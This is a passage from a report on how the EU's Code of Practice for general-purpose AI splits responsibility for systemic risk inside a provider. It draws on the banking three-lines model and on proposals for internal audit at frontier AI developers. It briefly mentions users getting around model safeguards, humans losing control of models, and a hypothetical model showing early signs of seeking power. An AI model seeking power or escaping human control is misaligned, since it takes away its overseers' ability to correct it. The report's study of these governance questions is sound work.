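# How the EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Divides Responsibility for Systemic Risk Inside a Provider

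## The Code of Practice, its legal status, and the company bodies it names

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary set of commitments for companies that develop general-purpose AI models (models that can do many different tasks, like those behind chatbots) and offer them in the European Union. Independent experts drafted it, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence. One of the Code's three chapters, on safety and security, is for the most capable models. Commitment 8 of that chapter covers who in the company decides what to do when a model may cause large-scale harm, who checks those decisions, and who tells the board whether the checks are good enough.

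The people who know a new model best are generally the people who built it, and they also want to release it. If they alone judge the danger, nobody without a stake in the launch examines it. Anyone else who judges it needs access to the model, some staff, and a way to report to the company's leadership.

In this report, a provider is a company that develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market. A Signatory is a provider that has signed the Code, or the chapter being discussed.

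### Which models carry the duties

Every provider of a general-purpose model must draw up technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with systemic risk have further obligations. The AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk that comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the Union market, and can spread at scale through the chain of companies that build on a model. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, whose drafting was led by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, specifies four such risks that every Signatory must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; humans losing control of a model; large-scale cyber-attacks; and the manipulation of large populations or of powerful decision-makers.

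The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (elementary arithmetic steps), according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. That is a hundred times the 10²³ above which the Commission's guidelines treat a model that can generate language as general-purpose. Because compute is only a proxy for what a model can do, a provider may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. As of May 2026, the Commission was reviewing the threshold.

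A provider whose model crosses the threshold must notify the Commission. Article 55(1) of the Act also requires the provider to evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave; assess and mitigate systemic risks; track and report serious incidents; and protect the model and its hardware against attack. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that maintains a reference site on the Act.

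Binding duties of this kind on model developers are rare. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) compared the EU with nineteen other jurisdictions that host no leading developer, and found that none of the nineteen requires developers to evaluate their models. The comparison excluded the United States and China. Only 22 percent of the provisions the paper recorded were binding law.

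### Where Commitment 8 stands in the chapter

Article 55 does not mention boards, chief executives or auditors. The drafters brought a provider's internal organisation into the Code by treating it as a form of mitigation. Recital 114 of the Act, an explanatory passage with no binding force of its own, gives accountability and governance processes as examples of what a provider's risk-management policies may include. In the chapter's glossary, Samwald and colleagues accordingly list "governance mitigations", which include Commitment 8, beside safety and security mitigations. On this reading, a provider that leaves it unclear who manages systemic risk has a gap in its mitigations, much as if it had left out a technical safeguard.

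The chapter has ten commitments, most of which cover stages in a model's life. Under Commitment 1, a Signatory adopts a Safety and Security Framework, a document describing how it manages systemic risk. Commitments 2 to 4 cover identifying the risks, analysing them and deciding whether they are acceptable. Commitments 5 and 6 cover safety and security measures, and Commitment 7 requires a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Commitments 9 and 10 cover serious incidents and documentation. Commitment 8 covers the people who do the work under the other commitments.

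Commitment 8 has three measures. Under Measure 8.1, Signatories define who is responsible for what, "across all levels of the organisation". Under Measure 8.2, their management bodies oversee whether the responsible people get adequate staff, money, information and computing power. Measure 8.3 covers risk culture, for example whether employees feel able to raise concerns and whether the company refrains from retaliating against those who report risks to the authorities. The European Commission's October 2026 legal analysis, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, concentrates on Measure 8.1 because "the need for clarification is greatest here".

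Under Commitment 1, the Framework must describe how the Signatory has allocated responsibility, and the Signatory must approve the Framework at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. A provider that follows the Code therefore has to allocate responsibility before launch. The AI Office receives the unredacted Framework within five business days of its approval. Signatories publish only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk.

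### What a signature does and does not do

Signing the Code is voluntary. The Act sets the obligations, and the Code describes one way to meet them. Article 55(2) allows providers to rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance with Article 55(1), and the Commission and the AI Board (a body of member-state representatives) have confirmed that this Code is adequate for that purpose. The law firm Paul, Weiss stressed in a client memo, *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, that the Code creates no binding obligations and does not extend existing ones.

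Adhering to the Code gives a provider less protection than a safe harbour would. The Code's stated objectives include the caveat that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance", so the AI Office could in principle find that a Signatory has followed every measure and still breached Article 55. The Act reserves a stronger effect, a presumption of conformity, for European harmonised standards, which are technical standards that the Commission requests from the EU's standards bodies. Under Measure 8.1, Signatories that adopt a standard arrangement of responsibilities are presumed to have fulfilled that measure, but the presumption does not extend to Article 55.

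The main benefit of signing is a simpler relationship with the regulator. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission focuses its enforcement for Signatories on whether they adhere to the Code, and it trusts them more because they are open about what they do. In the early period, the AI Office also treats a Signatory that has not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith. A Signatory may withdraw at any time. If the Code changes, the AI Office will invite Signatories to sign the new version.

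Providers that do not sign the Code owe the same duties under the Act and must show by "other adequate means" that they meet them. They have to report their measures to the AI Office and explain why those measures suffice. The Commission suggests a gap analysis comparing the provider's measures with the Code's. Non-signatories should also expect more requests for information and for access to their models, since the AI Office will know less about how they work. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, from the research organisation GovAI, adds that the Code informs the Commission's judgement of the alternatives that non-signatories put forward. A company that does not sign is therefore free to organise itself differently from Measure 8.1, but it will probably have to explain the difference.

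The list of signatories has changed over time. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported about 26 signatories on 1 August 2025. By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies. They include the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM, and the European developers Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha. The other 13 are Cohere, ServiceNow, WRITER, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Pleias, LINAGORA, Almawave, Domyn, Fastweb, Dweve, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta. Accexible, which was on the Commission's list in April 2026, was no longer there. A twenty-second company, xAI, has signed only the Safety and Security chapter and must show by other means that it complies with the rules on transparency and copyright. Under Commitment 8, xAI is a Signatory like the others.

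Meta announced in 2025 that it would not sign, and it is still not on the list of signatories. Neither are the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek. Fewer companies have to carry out Commitment 8 than are on the list. The Commission describes the chapter containing that commitment as relevant to a "small number of providers", those with systemic-risk models. Other companies may sign the chapter and must then specify which of their models they will apply it to, but the public list does not show which of the smaller firms have done so.

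The Commission used to be able to give the Code more force. The original Article 56(6) of the AI Act allowed it to approve a code of practice through an implementing act, a binding decision adopted under the scrutiny of the member states, and so give the code "general validity" within the Union. The Act did not define the phrase, but one plausible reading was that an approved code would have counted for companies that had never signed it. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, removed this power. Under the new Article 56(6), which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, the Commission only assesses whether a code is adequate, taking "utmost account" of the AI Board's opinion, and publishes the result.

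The Code thus remains voluntary, although the Commission may still set common rules by implementing act if the AI Office finds a code inadequate. The Omnibus did not change this power, which comes from Article 56(9). The Commission has found this Code adequate.

The Omnibus also affected Commitment 8 in a smaller way, by adding definitions of small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) and small mid-cap enterprises (SMCs) to the Act. Measure 8.1 allows both groups simpler arrangements. Because the Act's definitions take precedence over the chapter's glossary, they now determine which companies qualify for those arrangements.

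### The supervisory function and the executive function

Measure 8.1 assigns responsibilities to the "management body in its supervisory function" and the "management body in its executive function" rather than to "the board" or "the chief executive". It uses these terms because company law differs from country to country, and a rule that named a supervisory board would make no sense for a company without one.

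Samwald and colleagues define the management body as a corporate organ, appointed under national law, that has an executive and a supervisory function. The executive function is to set strategy and run the organisation day to day, and the supervisory function is to oversee and monitor the executives' decisions. Depending on national law, different people within one body or distinct parts of the body may perform the two functions.

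Much of this wording comes from banking law. The European Union's *Directive 2013/36/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013), which governs the licensing and supervision of banks, defines a management body as the body or bodies, appointed under national law, that set an institution's "strategy, objectives and overall direction" and "oversee and monitor management decision-making". It defines the management body in its supervisory function as that same body when it oversees and monitors those decisions. The glossary entry does not cite the directive, but several phrases are nearly identical, and the directive also allows functions to be divided between "different bodies or different members within one body".

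EU authorities had been concerned about the supervisory function for some time. Their guidelines on the management bodies of banks and investment firms (available on Better Regulation) start from the finding that supervisory functions in a number of firms had failed to oversee and challenge the managers. This lack of oversight contributed to excessive risk-taking, and then to the failure of individual institutions and wider problems in the financial system.

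The Code does not follow banking law exactly. Its "executive function" corresponds to the "management function" in banking law, a term introduced by a 2024 amendment to the directive. More importantly, the Code has no separate category for senior managers who are not board members. The amended directive, as set out in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2021)663* (2024), defines senior management as people who run the institution day to day and answer to the management body "but are not members of that body". The Code's examples of people in the executive function include a Head of Research, a Head of Product and a Vice President, who in many companies do not sit on any board.

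The Code's terms fit some companies better than others. A German stock corporation (*Aktiengesellschaft*) has a management board, which runs the business, and a supervisory board, which appoints and monitors the management board. German law forbids anyone to sit on both. The Code's terms need almost no interpretation in this case, because the supervisory board is the supervisory function and the management board is the executive function. If the supervisory board sets up a risk committee to oversee systemic risk, no member of that committee can also run the research programme.

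American companies have one board. Suppose a developer's board has seven outside directors and two who also work for the company, as chief executive and head of research. The supervisory function is the outside directors when they oversee management, and the executive function is the two insiders together with other top executives. Because people from both functions sit on the same board, when all nine directors discuss whether a model is safe to release, the head of research helps to supervise his or her own decision. A committee of outside directors solves that problem, and Measure 8.1 also allows a Signatory to use "another suitable independent body", such as a council, in place of the supervisory function.

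The lack of a category for senior managers matters at the same company. If only directors can belong to the management body, the body's executive function has two members, and a chief risk officer who is not a director belongs to neither function. The job titles in the Code suggest a looser reading, in which top executives count whether or not they have a board seat. The chapter's rule of interpretation also supports this reading, since Signatories are to read every measure in light of its purpose, the assessment and mitigation of systemic risk. The looser reading makes more sense for American providers, though it is hard to reconcile with the glossary's phrase "corporate organ".

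Banking law bars the chair of a bank's supervisory function from also serving as its chief executive. The General Court (2018), the lower of the EU's two courts, considered that rule in four joined cases brought by French regional banks. It upheld the European Central Bank's refusal to let the chairs of the banks' boards also count as persons who effectively direct the business. Commitment 8 contains no equivalent rule, so a Signatory's chief executive may chair its board.

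Signatories allocate four responsibilities across these two functions, the operational teams, and any internal or external auditors. Systemic risk oversight means supervising the company's processes for assessing and mitigating systemic risk. Systemic risk ownership means managing the risks themselves, including the response to serious incidents. Systemic risk support and monitoring means helping with the risk processes and monitoring them. Systemic risk assurance means telling the supervisory function, or another suitable independent body, whether those processes are adequate.

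## 1990s to 2020: the three-lines model in banks and auditing

Banks divided responsibility for financial risk long before the Code's drafters did the same for systemic risk. Under the three-lines model, the people whose business creates a risk also manage it. Specialists in risk and compliance help them and check their work. Internal auditors examine both groups and report their findings to the board.

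Internal audit here means, as it does in corporate governance, a department that evaluates whether the company's risk management, controls and governance work, and that reports to the board. Schuett (2023) explains in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that people often use the term more loosely, for any audit that a company carries out on itself. A team that tests its own company's products is doing an internal audit only in this looser sense.

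### Origins and spread

Nobody seems to know who invented the model. Zhivitskaya looked for its origins as part of a doctoral thesis, *The practice of Risk Oversight since the Global Financial Crisis* (2015), which drew on 61 interviews and 17 weeks of observation at major financial institutions in London. Some writers trace the phrase "three lines of defence" to the military and others to sport, but Zhivitskaya found no consensus. Online searches for the years before 2003 mostly turned up articles about immunology and warfare.

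The idea is slightly older than the name. In 1999 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, listed several forms of oversight for banks, including direct supervision within each business area and independent risk management and audit functions. In 2003 the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the British financial regulator, reported that a number of firms had adopted "three lines of defence": business managers, risk functions and internal audit. Zhivitskaya found no earlier mention in the FSA's public documents, and the firms appear to have adopted the model without the regulator requiring it. In the FSA's description, each line reported to different executives, so the auditors did not yet answer to the board as they do in later versions.

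The model became popular after the financial crisis of 2007–2009. The chair of one bank's risk committee told Zhivitskaya that they had worked in banking for 12 or 13 years before hearing much about it. Regulators blamed the crisis partly on poor risk management and began to recommend the model. It was a key part of the Basel Committee's 2011 principles for operational risk, according to *Three lines of defence model comes under attack*, an article on the trade site Risk.net. The Committee returned to it in guidance on internal audit in 2012 and on corporate governance in 2015. The 2015 guidance, as quoted on RAAS Consulting's blog (2016), gives the business line "ownership" of risk, a word the Code also uses. In 2021, the European Banking Authority, which issues guidelines for EU banks and their supervisors, also recommended the model.

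Surveys suggest that the model is now very widely used. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) cites two of them. In a 2015 survey by Huibers of 14,518 internal audit professionals in 166 countries, 75 percent of those who had heard of the model said that their organisation followed it. Bantleon and colleagues surveyed 415 heads of internal audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland in 2021, and 88 percent said that their organisation had implemented the model. In financial institutions, the figure was 96 percent. Both surveys relied on answers from auditors, who have a professional interest in the model, and neither could show how closely a company's daily practice matched its organisation chart.

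### The 2013 position paper and a trading desk

In January 2013, the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), an international professional association, published the best-known version of the model in a position paper, *The Three Lines of Defense in Effective Risk Management and Control*. The paper was meant to help large companies coordinate their risk managers, compliance officers, fraud investigators, quality inspectors and auditors, whose work could overlap or leave gaps. In the IIA's model, the first line owns and manages risks, the second oversees them, and the third provides independent assurance. The IIA treated boards and senior managers as the people the lines serve, not as a line themselves.

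Suppose a bank lets one of its trading desks hold at most €200 million of mortgage-backed securities. One afternoon the desk's holdings reach €230 million.

The traders and their manager are the first line. They earn the revenue and are also responsible for keeping the risk within bounds. The desk's own system flags the breach that day, and the manager must sell securities or ask for a higher limit. If the system had missed the breach, the manager would have to repair the system. *The "four lines of defence model" for financial institutions* (Arndorfer and Minto, 2015) points out that people at this level can check individual transactions every day and know where the process is weak.

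The risk department is the second line. It helped the desk define the limit, and it monitors whether the desk keeps to it. It also values the securities itself instead of accepting the traders' prices, and tests the models behind those prices. If it finds that the desk has overvalued its holdings, it challenges the manager and reports the problem, typically to a chief risk officer. In the IIA's 2013 scheme, this line reports primarily to management and has only limited independence. Its staff may redesign the controls they monitor, so the IIA concluded that they "cannot offer truly independent analyses" to the board.

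Internal audit is the third line. At least once a year, the auditors assess which parts of the bank carry the most risk after controls, and they concentrate their audits there instead of watching the mortgage desk every day. If they audit that desk, they might take a sample of past breaches and check how quickly the traders corrected them and whether the risk department followed up. Their report goes to senior management and to the board, usually through its audit committee.

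The auditors answer to the board because the chief executive manages both the traders and the risk department. An auditor who depended on the chief executive for a job and a budget would have good reason to be lenient with either. The board also relies on the managers it is supposed to supervise for most of what it knows about the bank's risks. The IIA's 2020 text therefore makes the board responsible for hiring and firing the head of internal audit, approving and funding the audit plan, and meeting the head of audit without management present. Auditors must also have unrestricted access to the people and records they need. The head of audit may still report to a senior manager on administrative matters.

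Pay can affect independence as much as reporting lines do. At one institution Zhivitskaya observed, bonuses for staff in the business and the risk department depended partly on the company's results, often with a weight of about half. Internal auditors' bonuses depended only on their personal performance, so they would not lose money by uncovering a problem that reduced published profit. A new chief risk officer then moved the risk department onto the auditors' scheme. One senior employee there objected that a good challenge to a business proposal should improve the company's return, and that risk staff should share in it.

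Losses at two banks show how the arrangement can fail even when people in the right posts notice a problem. At Société Générale, the trader Jérôme Kerviel held unauthorised speculative positions for more than a year before the bank uncovered them in 2008. According to Arndorfer and Minto, the back office and the risk control department made multiple inquiries about irregularities in his trades, but Kerviel lied and nobody challenged his answers forcefully enough. At UBS, which lost heavily on American mortgages in 2007, internal auditors reviewed the critical trading desk and found weaknesses in its controls, but took several months to finish their report. Meanwhile, general reports to top management watered down the information about the bank's exposure.

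### The 2020 revision

In July 2020 the IIA replaced the 2013 scheme with the "Three Lines Model". It dropped the word "defence" to remove "connotations of controlling and avoiding risk", according to the British and Irish auditors' institute (Chartered IIA's *Explained*, 2020). The IIA (2020) argued in its announcement that decisions about risk are as much about seizing opportunities as about defensive moves.

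The revision rests on six principles. They cover governance in general, the roles of the governing body, management's first- and second-line roles, the role of internal audit, the independence of internal audit, and the creation and protection of value. "Governing body" means the people accountable to stakeholders for the organisation's success, in most companies the board. The IIA assigned the following roles inside the organisation:

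| Role | What it involves | Main accountability |
|---|---|---|
| Governing body | Decides how much risk the organisation will accept; delegates responsibility and resources to management; oversees risk management; establishes and oversees internal audit | Stakeholders |
| Management, first-line roles | Provide products and services to clients; manage the risks; maintain controls; ensure compliance with legal and ethical expectations; report to the governing body | Governing body |
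| Management, second-line roles | Provide expertise, support, monitoring and challenge on risk; analyse and report on whether risk management is adequate and effective | Management, in some organisations with a direct line to the governing body |
| Internal audit, third-line roles | Gives independent and objective assurance and advice on whether governance and risk management are adequate and effective | Governing body |

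The model also includes external assurance providers, such as outside auditors, who provide additional assurance where the law requires it or where management or the governing body asks for it.

The lines in this version are roles, and a company need not have a department for each. The numbering does not imply a sequence, since people in all the lines work at the same time. The IIA also placed support services such as human resources and building services in the first line. Earlier versions had differed on where to put such services. Zhivitskaya compared diagrams by the four largest audit firms and found that PwC put human resources in the first line, while KPMG put it in the second. The consultancy McKinsey put compliance in the third line in 2012 and in the second in 2014.

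The largest change concerns combining roles. In 2013 the IIA said that risk management is normally strongest with three separate lines. It accepted combinations in exceptional cases, especially in small organisations, and advised companies to tell the board about the effects and to consider separating the roles later. In 2020 the IIA wrote simply that "first and second line roles may be blended or separated". A department, a team or even one individual may hold both kinds of role. At the bank in the example, the manager of the mortgage desk could also be responsible for challenging the desk's risk-taking. The IIA does not explain how someone in that position would challenge their own decisions.

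A company that wants more separation between its second line and management can have its chief risk officer report directly to the board, and the IIA notes that financial regulators often require this. But the IIA says that even then, second-line roles are "never fully independent from management", because their advice and challenge are part of how management makes decisions. The first line also remains responsible for managing risk when the chief risk officer reports to the board.

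The IIA did not give internal audit the same freedom. To protect their independence, auditors stay out of management decisions and do not give assurance on work they are, or recently were, responsible for. If the head of audit also runs the compliance programme, for example, the board must bring in a qualified third party to provide assurance on compliance.

The IIA updated the paper again in September 2024 to match the glossary of its new auditing standards. The roles and the sentence on blending stayed the same, but the definition of assurance changed from "independent confirmation and confidence" to a statement intended to increase stakeholders' confidence about a subject "when compared to established criteria". An auditor reviewing the mortgage desk can use the desk's limits and the bank's written policies as criteria. The definition is harder to apply where a company has not yet settled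 what counts as adequate risk management.

### Criticism from Parliament, supervisors and bankers

The harshest official criticism came from the UK's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, set up after banks were caught manipulating the LIBOR interest rate. Its final report in June 2013 found that the three lines appeared "to have promoted a wholly misplaced sense of security". Rhizome's consultancy article *Who's on first, what's on second, who's covering third?* (2019) reproduces the passage. The Chartered IIA's *Risk management and internal audit* summarises the reasons, which were that the lines had become blurred and that front-line staff, whose pay depended on revenue, had more status than compliance, risk and audit staff.

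The Parliamentary Commission had already studied HBOS in detail. The bank, formed by the merger of Halifax and Bank of Scotland, had expanded rapidly into risky commercial lending and needed a government rescue. HM Treasury's *The Government's response to the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards* (2013) recounts the findings. Each division of HBOS was largely responsible for managing its own risk. The central risk department was weak and its directors lacked specialist expertise, while the board knew too little about what several divisions were doing. A bank with these weaknesses could still have a business, a risk department and an audit team on its organisation chart.

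The Parliamentary Commission saw blurred lines as a cause of failure and wanted to keep the lines but separate them more firmly. It recommended that the heads of risk, compliance and internal audit have direct access to board members, independence from senior management, and enough pay to preserve that independence. It also recommended that a bank be able to dismiss them only if all its non-executive directors agreed. The Government agreed with the approach and asked the regulator to consider consulting on rules for the head of risk. Seven years later, the IIA did nearly the opposite, making it an ordinary option to blend the first two lines, subject to whatever regulators require. The difference may be partly because Parliament was concerned with large banks, while the IIA was writing for organisations of every kind.

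Arndorfer and Minto, writing in a series of the Bank for International Settlements, identified four weaknesses in how the model worked at banks:

- Traders and other risk-takers have an incentive to put revenue ahead of control.
- Risk and compliance departments lack real independence. Even where they formally report to the board, they usually deal with senior management day to day, and over time they may adopt the views of the people they monitor.
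- Staff in those departments often have less experience and lower pay than the risk-takers, and may be unable to challenge a complex model or valuation.
- Internal audit depends on a subjective assessment of where the risks are. If the auditors misjudge it, they spend their time on the wrong parts of the bank.

As a remedy, Arndorfer and Minto proposed a fourth line made up of external auditors and banking supervisors. Both groups would remain outside the bank but have a defined role in its control system and exchange information with its internal auditors. Arndorfer and Minto acknowledged that this might let confidential information about one bank reach another, and that additional disclosure duties might lead people to behave worse.

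The case for a fourth line is weaker than the diagnosis. HBOS already had a supervisor, the FSA, and the Parliamentary Commission found that concerns about the bank's rapid growth had not led to proper follow-up. At Société Générale, several people asked questions and accepted poor answers, and another group of reviewers could easily have done the same. A fourth line would help most where outsiders have expertise or authority that the bank's own staff lack.

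*Three Lines of Defence* (Davies and Zhivitskaya, 2018), the best-known academic critique, describes the model's origins as opaque and its effectiveness as untested, and notes that outsiders do little to validate firms' controls. It also reports the argument that spreading responsibility for risk reduces accountability. Schuett quotes its line that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". For example, a trader may take less care because the risk department will check the trade, and the risk department may take less care because an audit will follow.

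Directors whom Zhivitskaya interviewed for the earlier thesis had a similar worry. One thought banks put too little emphasis on the first line, which they considered the most important. Another feared that the model takes responsibility away from the business. One interviewee said that a bank could have someone from risk or compliance shadow every employee, but that it would be expensive and "not a very nice place to work probably". Even so, the directors generally accepted the model, which one called "probably the least worst".

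Many banks have adapted the model. *The three lines of defence*, another Risk.net article, reports that HSBC, Deutsche Bank and Santander are among those that revised their frameworks, for example by adding intermediate lines or by assigning staff by what they do instead of by department. Some banks placed risk controllers inside the business units, which brought expertise closer to the traders but was costly and left the first line top-heavy. Soin, Varoutsa and Taylor, in *Blurred lines*, interviewed nine people in first-line roles and ten in second-line roles at financial firms, and found that organisations interpreted the model differently. For many of the front-line staff, the risk practices predated the model. A 2023 review by the Financial Markets Standards Board, an industry body, credited the model with focusing attention on risk management. The review also warned of siloed knowledge,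 disputed accountability and excessive duplication, according to the law firm Burges Salmon's *FMSB publishes spotlight review on the three lines model*.

### Replies to the critics

Defenders of the model mostly blame how companies use it. *Whose Line Is It Anyway?*, a paper by Daisley, McGuire and colleagues from the consultancy Oliver Wyman, argues that the model's foundations are sound and that institutions get poor results because they adopt it half-heartedly. The Chartered IIA concedes that the model cannot guarantee success, especially where the lines do not challenge each other effectively. According to ICAS's *Internal audit*, the Chartered IIA called the model "not a silver bullet" in 2017 and added that much depends on the audit function's standing and resources.

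These replies fit the known cases fairly well. Kerviel's colleagues had the job of questioning his trades, and they did it badly. But the model's defenders could give the same reply after any failure. If good outcomes count in the model's favour and bad ones count as poor implementation, no scandal could show that the design is at fault. A more useful defence would specify in advance what proper implementation requires, such as who can dismiss the head of risk or how quickly an audit report must reach the board.

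Despite their doubts, Davies and Zhivitskaya did not recommend abandoning the model. Schuett quotes their judgement that it was still "the most carefully articulated risk management system" anyone had produced. They also argued that adding more lines would over-complicate it, and that neither firms nor regulators wanted structural changes at the time.

### What empirical studies have found

There is more research on internal audit than on the three-lines model as a whole. In the study that Schuett describes in most detail, Carcello and colleagues (2020) surveyed heads of internal audit at 37 multinational companies in Germany and compared audited with non-audited business units inside the same company. Managers of the audited units perceived a greater decline in risk. The comparison sensibly removes differences between companies, but the sample is small, and the study measured managers' beliefs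 about risk, which an audit could change without making the unit safer. Auditors also tend to choose riskier units, so the two groups may differ before any audit begins.

Lin and colleagues (2011) and Oussii and Taktak (2018) found that internal audit helps strengthen companies' control systems, and three further studies linked it to better prevention or detection of fraud. Jiang, Messier and Wood (2020) found that it is associated with financial performance. These associations could also arise because well-run companies are more likely to pay for a good audit department. Other research examines how hard it is for internal auditors to stay independent of senior management, and Schuett lists capture by management as one of internal audit's main limitations.

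There is very little evidence on how well the three lines work as a whole. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the model reduces risk, keeps boards better informed or improves compliance. The closest is a 2022 study by Andersen, Sax and Giannozzi of the 500 largest companies in Denmark, which found that companies that adhered more closely to first- and second-line practices had better financial performance. That result does not cover internal audit, and financial performance is a poor measure of safety, particularly when much of the harm from a failure would fall on people outside the company.

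Schuett offers tentative reasons for the gap. Researchers cannot easily run randomised trials on how companies organise themselves, and they may prefer to study financial performance because practitioners care about it most. The model is also so adaptable that two companies using it may have little in common. The 2020 revision probably made that last problem worse, since companies can now say they follow the model whether they separate their risk department from the business or merge the two.

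## 2022 to 2024: proposals to apply the model to AI developers

In 2022, no leading AI developer appeared to use the three-lines model. Schuett, then a research fellow at GovAI, found no mention of it in the big technology companies' securities filings, although the companies all seemed to have an internal audit department. Smaller laboratories such as OpenAI and DeepMind did not seem to use it either. The audit firm PwC and the US standards agency NIST had briefly suggested the model for AI, but neither had worked out which teams would do what.

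### Which teams belong in which line

Schuett's 2022 paper on the three lines gave separate advice to large technology companies and to medium-sized laboratories:

| | Large technology company | Medium-sized laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| First line: run the work and manage its risks | Managers of individual AI products, then managers of product areas, then an executive such as the chief technology officer | Leaders of research projects, then heads of research areas, then an executive such as the chief scientific officer |
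| Second line: support and challenge | The existing risk department, with a wider remit, and the legal and compliance team | A new risk team, or people in other teams who take on risk duties, and the legal and compliance team |
| Third line: internal audit | AI specialists within the existing audit department | A new audit team, or at least one person |

A research leader in the first line might consult databases of past incidents, fine-tune a model on selected data to make it safer, or let outsiders use it only through an interface that the company controls. Schuett advises against splitting ultimate responsibility among several executives, since that can dilute it. Risk managers and lawyers write policies, train researchers and track indicators such as the number of incidents. The chief risk officer is responsible for the risk management process and reports to the chief executive and the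 board's risk committee. Internal auditors check everyone else's work, and may hire outside auditors or a red team (people who attack a model to find its weaknesses). They also assess whether the three lines are working.

Many developers have technical safety, ethics or policy teams that could challenge the researchers. Schuett observed that these teams rarely saw risk management as their job, and concluded that companies should "arguably" avoid giving them second-line duties. This seems a weak reason, because a company can change a team's job. Without safety researchers, who know most about dangerous models, a risk department may also lack the expertise to challenge a research leader, a weakness that Arndorfer and Minto identified at banks.

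### The failures the model was meant to prevent

Schuett expected the model to help with three problems. One is gaps in coverage, where two teams each assume that the other is handling a risk, or nobody is responsible for it. The company may then underestimate the total risk and release an unsafe system. Schuett answers the possible objection that such gaps are rare or concern only minor risks by citing the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. Some of these incidents are classed as moderate or severe. But he concedes that no public data show how many of them came from gaps in coverage, so the database is weak evidence that a better division of responsibility would have prevented them.

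Another problem is risk management that seems adequate but fails in practice. A company might rely on a single list of possible risks, or not foresee that someone will deliberately get around a safeguard. Schuett thinks auditors would catch some of these weaknesses, and considers this one of the best arguments for the model. He accepts that developers already take great care when the stakes are obviously high, for example by assessing their most advanced AI models at length before release, but would not rely on them to do so in less obvious cases.

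The last problem is a poorly informed board. The board can replace the chief executive or block a partnership, but its outside directors work part-time and, like a bank's, depend on the executives for information. Internal auditors would give them another source. Schuett acknowledges that auditors in other industries have often intervened too late or sided with management, and replies that this depends on how a company sets up internal audit and whom it hires. That may be true, but supporters of the model offered the same hard-to-test defence after the banking failures.

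Schuett acknowledges that there is little evidence for his case, which he describes as theoretical and based on "abstract plausibility considerations". He also doubts that the model would help a developer much with hiring or, at that time, with financing costs.

### The argument for internal audit

In a second paper, published in 2023 and later revised, Schuett concentrated on internal audit at developers of frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The argument runs as follows:

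1. Frontier models can develop dangerous capabilities that nobody predicted, and developers cannot test for all of them. Once a model is out, users can bypass its safeguards, and others can copy or steal it.
2. Many of the risks have no precedent, and the methods for assessing them are young. Some of a developer's methods will therefore probably be flawed.
3. The researchers and engineers who build a model want to release it quickly, so they may play down worrying results, perhaps without realising it.
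4. The board has the power to intervene, but executives may tell it what they think it wants to hear.
5. The board therefore needs people who look for flaws in the company's risk management and who do not answer to the executives.

A chief risk officer reports to the board on how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit advises it on how reliable that report is. Schuett found no public evidence that frontier developers had anyone doing the auditor's job.

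Safety frameworks are a good example. When Schuett revised the paper, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published frameworks that committed them to pausing development or deployment if their safety measures were inadequate for a model's capabilities. A pause would be extremely costly, which gives everyone involved a reason to conclude that the measures are adequate. Auditors could attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to find out whether the company was following its framework in substance or only as a formality.

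Schuett adds that auditors could protect whistleblowers. For example, if an engineer believed that a model showed early signs of seeking power, and the research leader threatened to fire the engineer for saying so, an auditor could take the concern to the board while keeping sensitive details inside the company. Schuett admits that this is not a typical task for internal auditors.

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and several directors then had to resign. They had reportedly felt that Altman withheld information from them. Schuett uses the episode to show how much can depend on what a board knows, but says it is hard to tell whether internal audit would have changed anything.

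Schuett considers three drawbacks. First, auditors cause delays. OpenAI held GPT-4 back for six months in 2022 and 2023 while it studied the model's risks and made it safer, and Schuett thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws that delayed the launch by further weeks or months. He replies that a delay can also benefit the developer, citing Alphabet's loss of $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. The example is not very convincing, since an audit of risk management might easily have missed a few wrong answers. Second, senior managers can find informal ways to influence auditors who are officially independent. Third, the benefits depend on individual auditors, few of whom know both AI and auditing.

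By this time some developers had already hired outside evaluators, who may be more independent than internal staff, to test their models. Schuett gives several reasons why outside evaluators cannot replace internal audit: they may lack context, companies may not want to show them unreleased research, and their work usually covers only one point in time. They also mostly tested models, and hardly anyone examined how the developers governed themselves. A model can pass an outside test even if its developer has failed to implement parts of its safety framework.

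Schuett does not think internal auditors can replace outsiders either, because management has less influence over outsiders. He recommends using both, with shared terms, threat models and risk thresholds, so that the board can compare their reports.

### What experts thought in 2023

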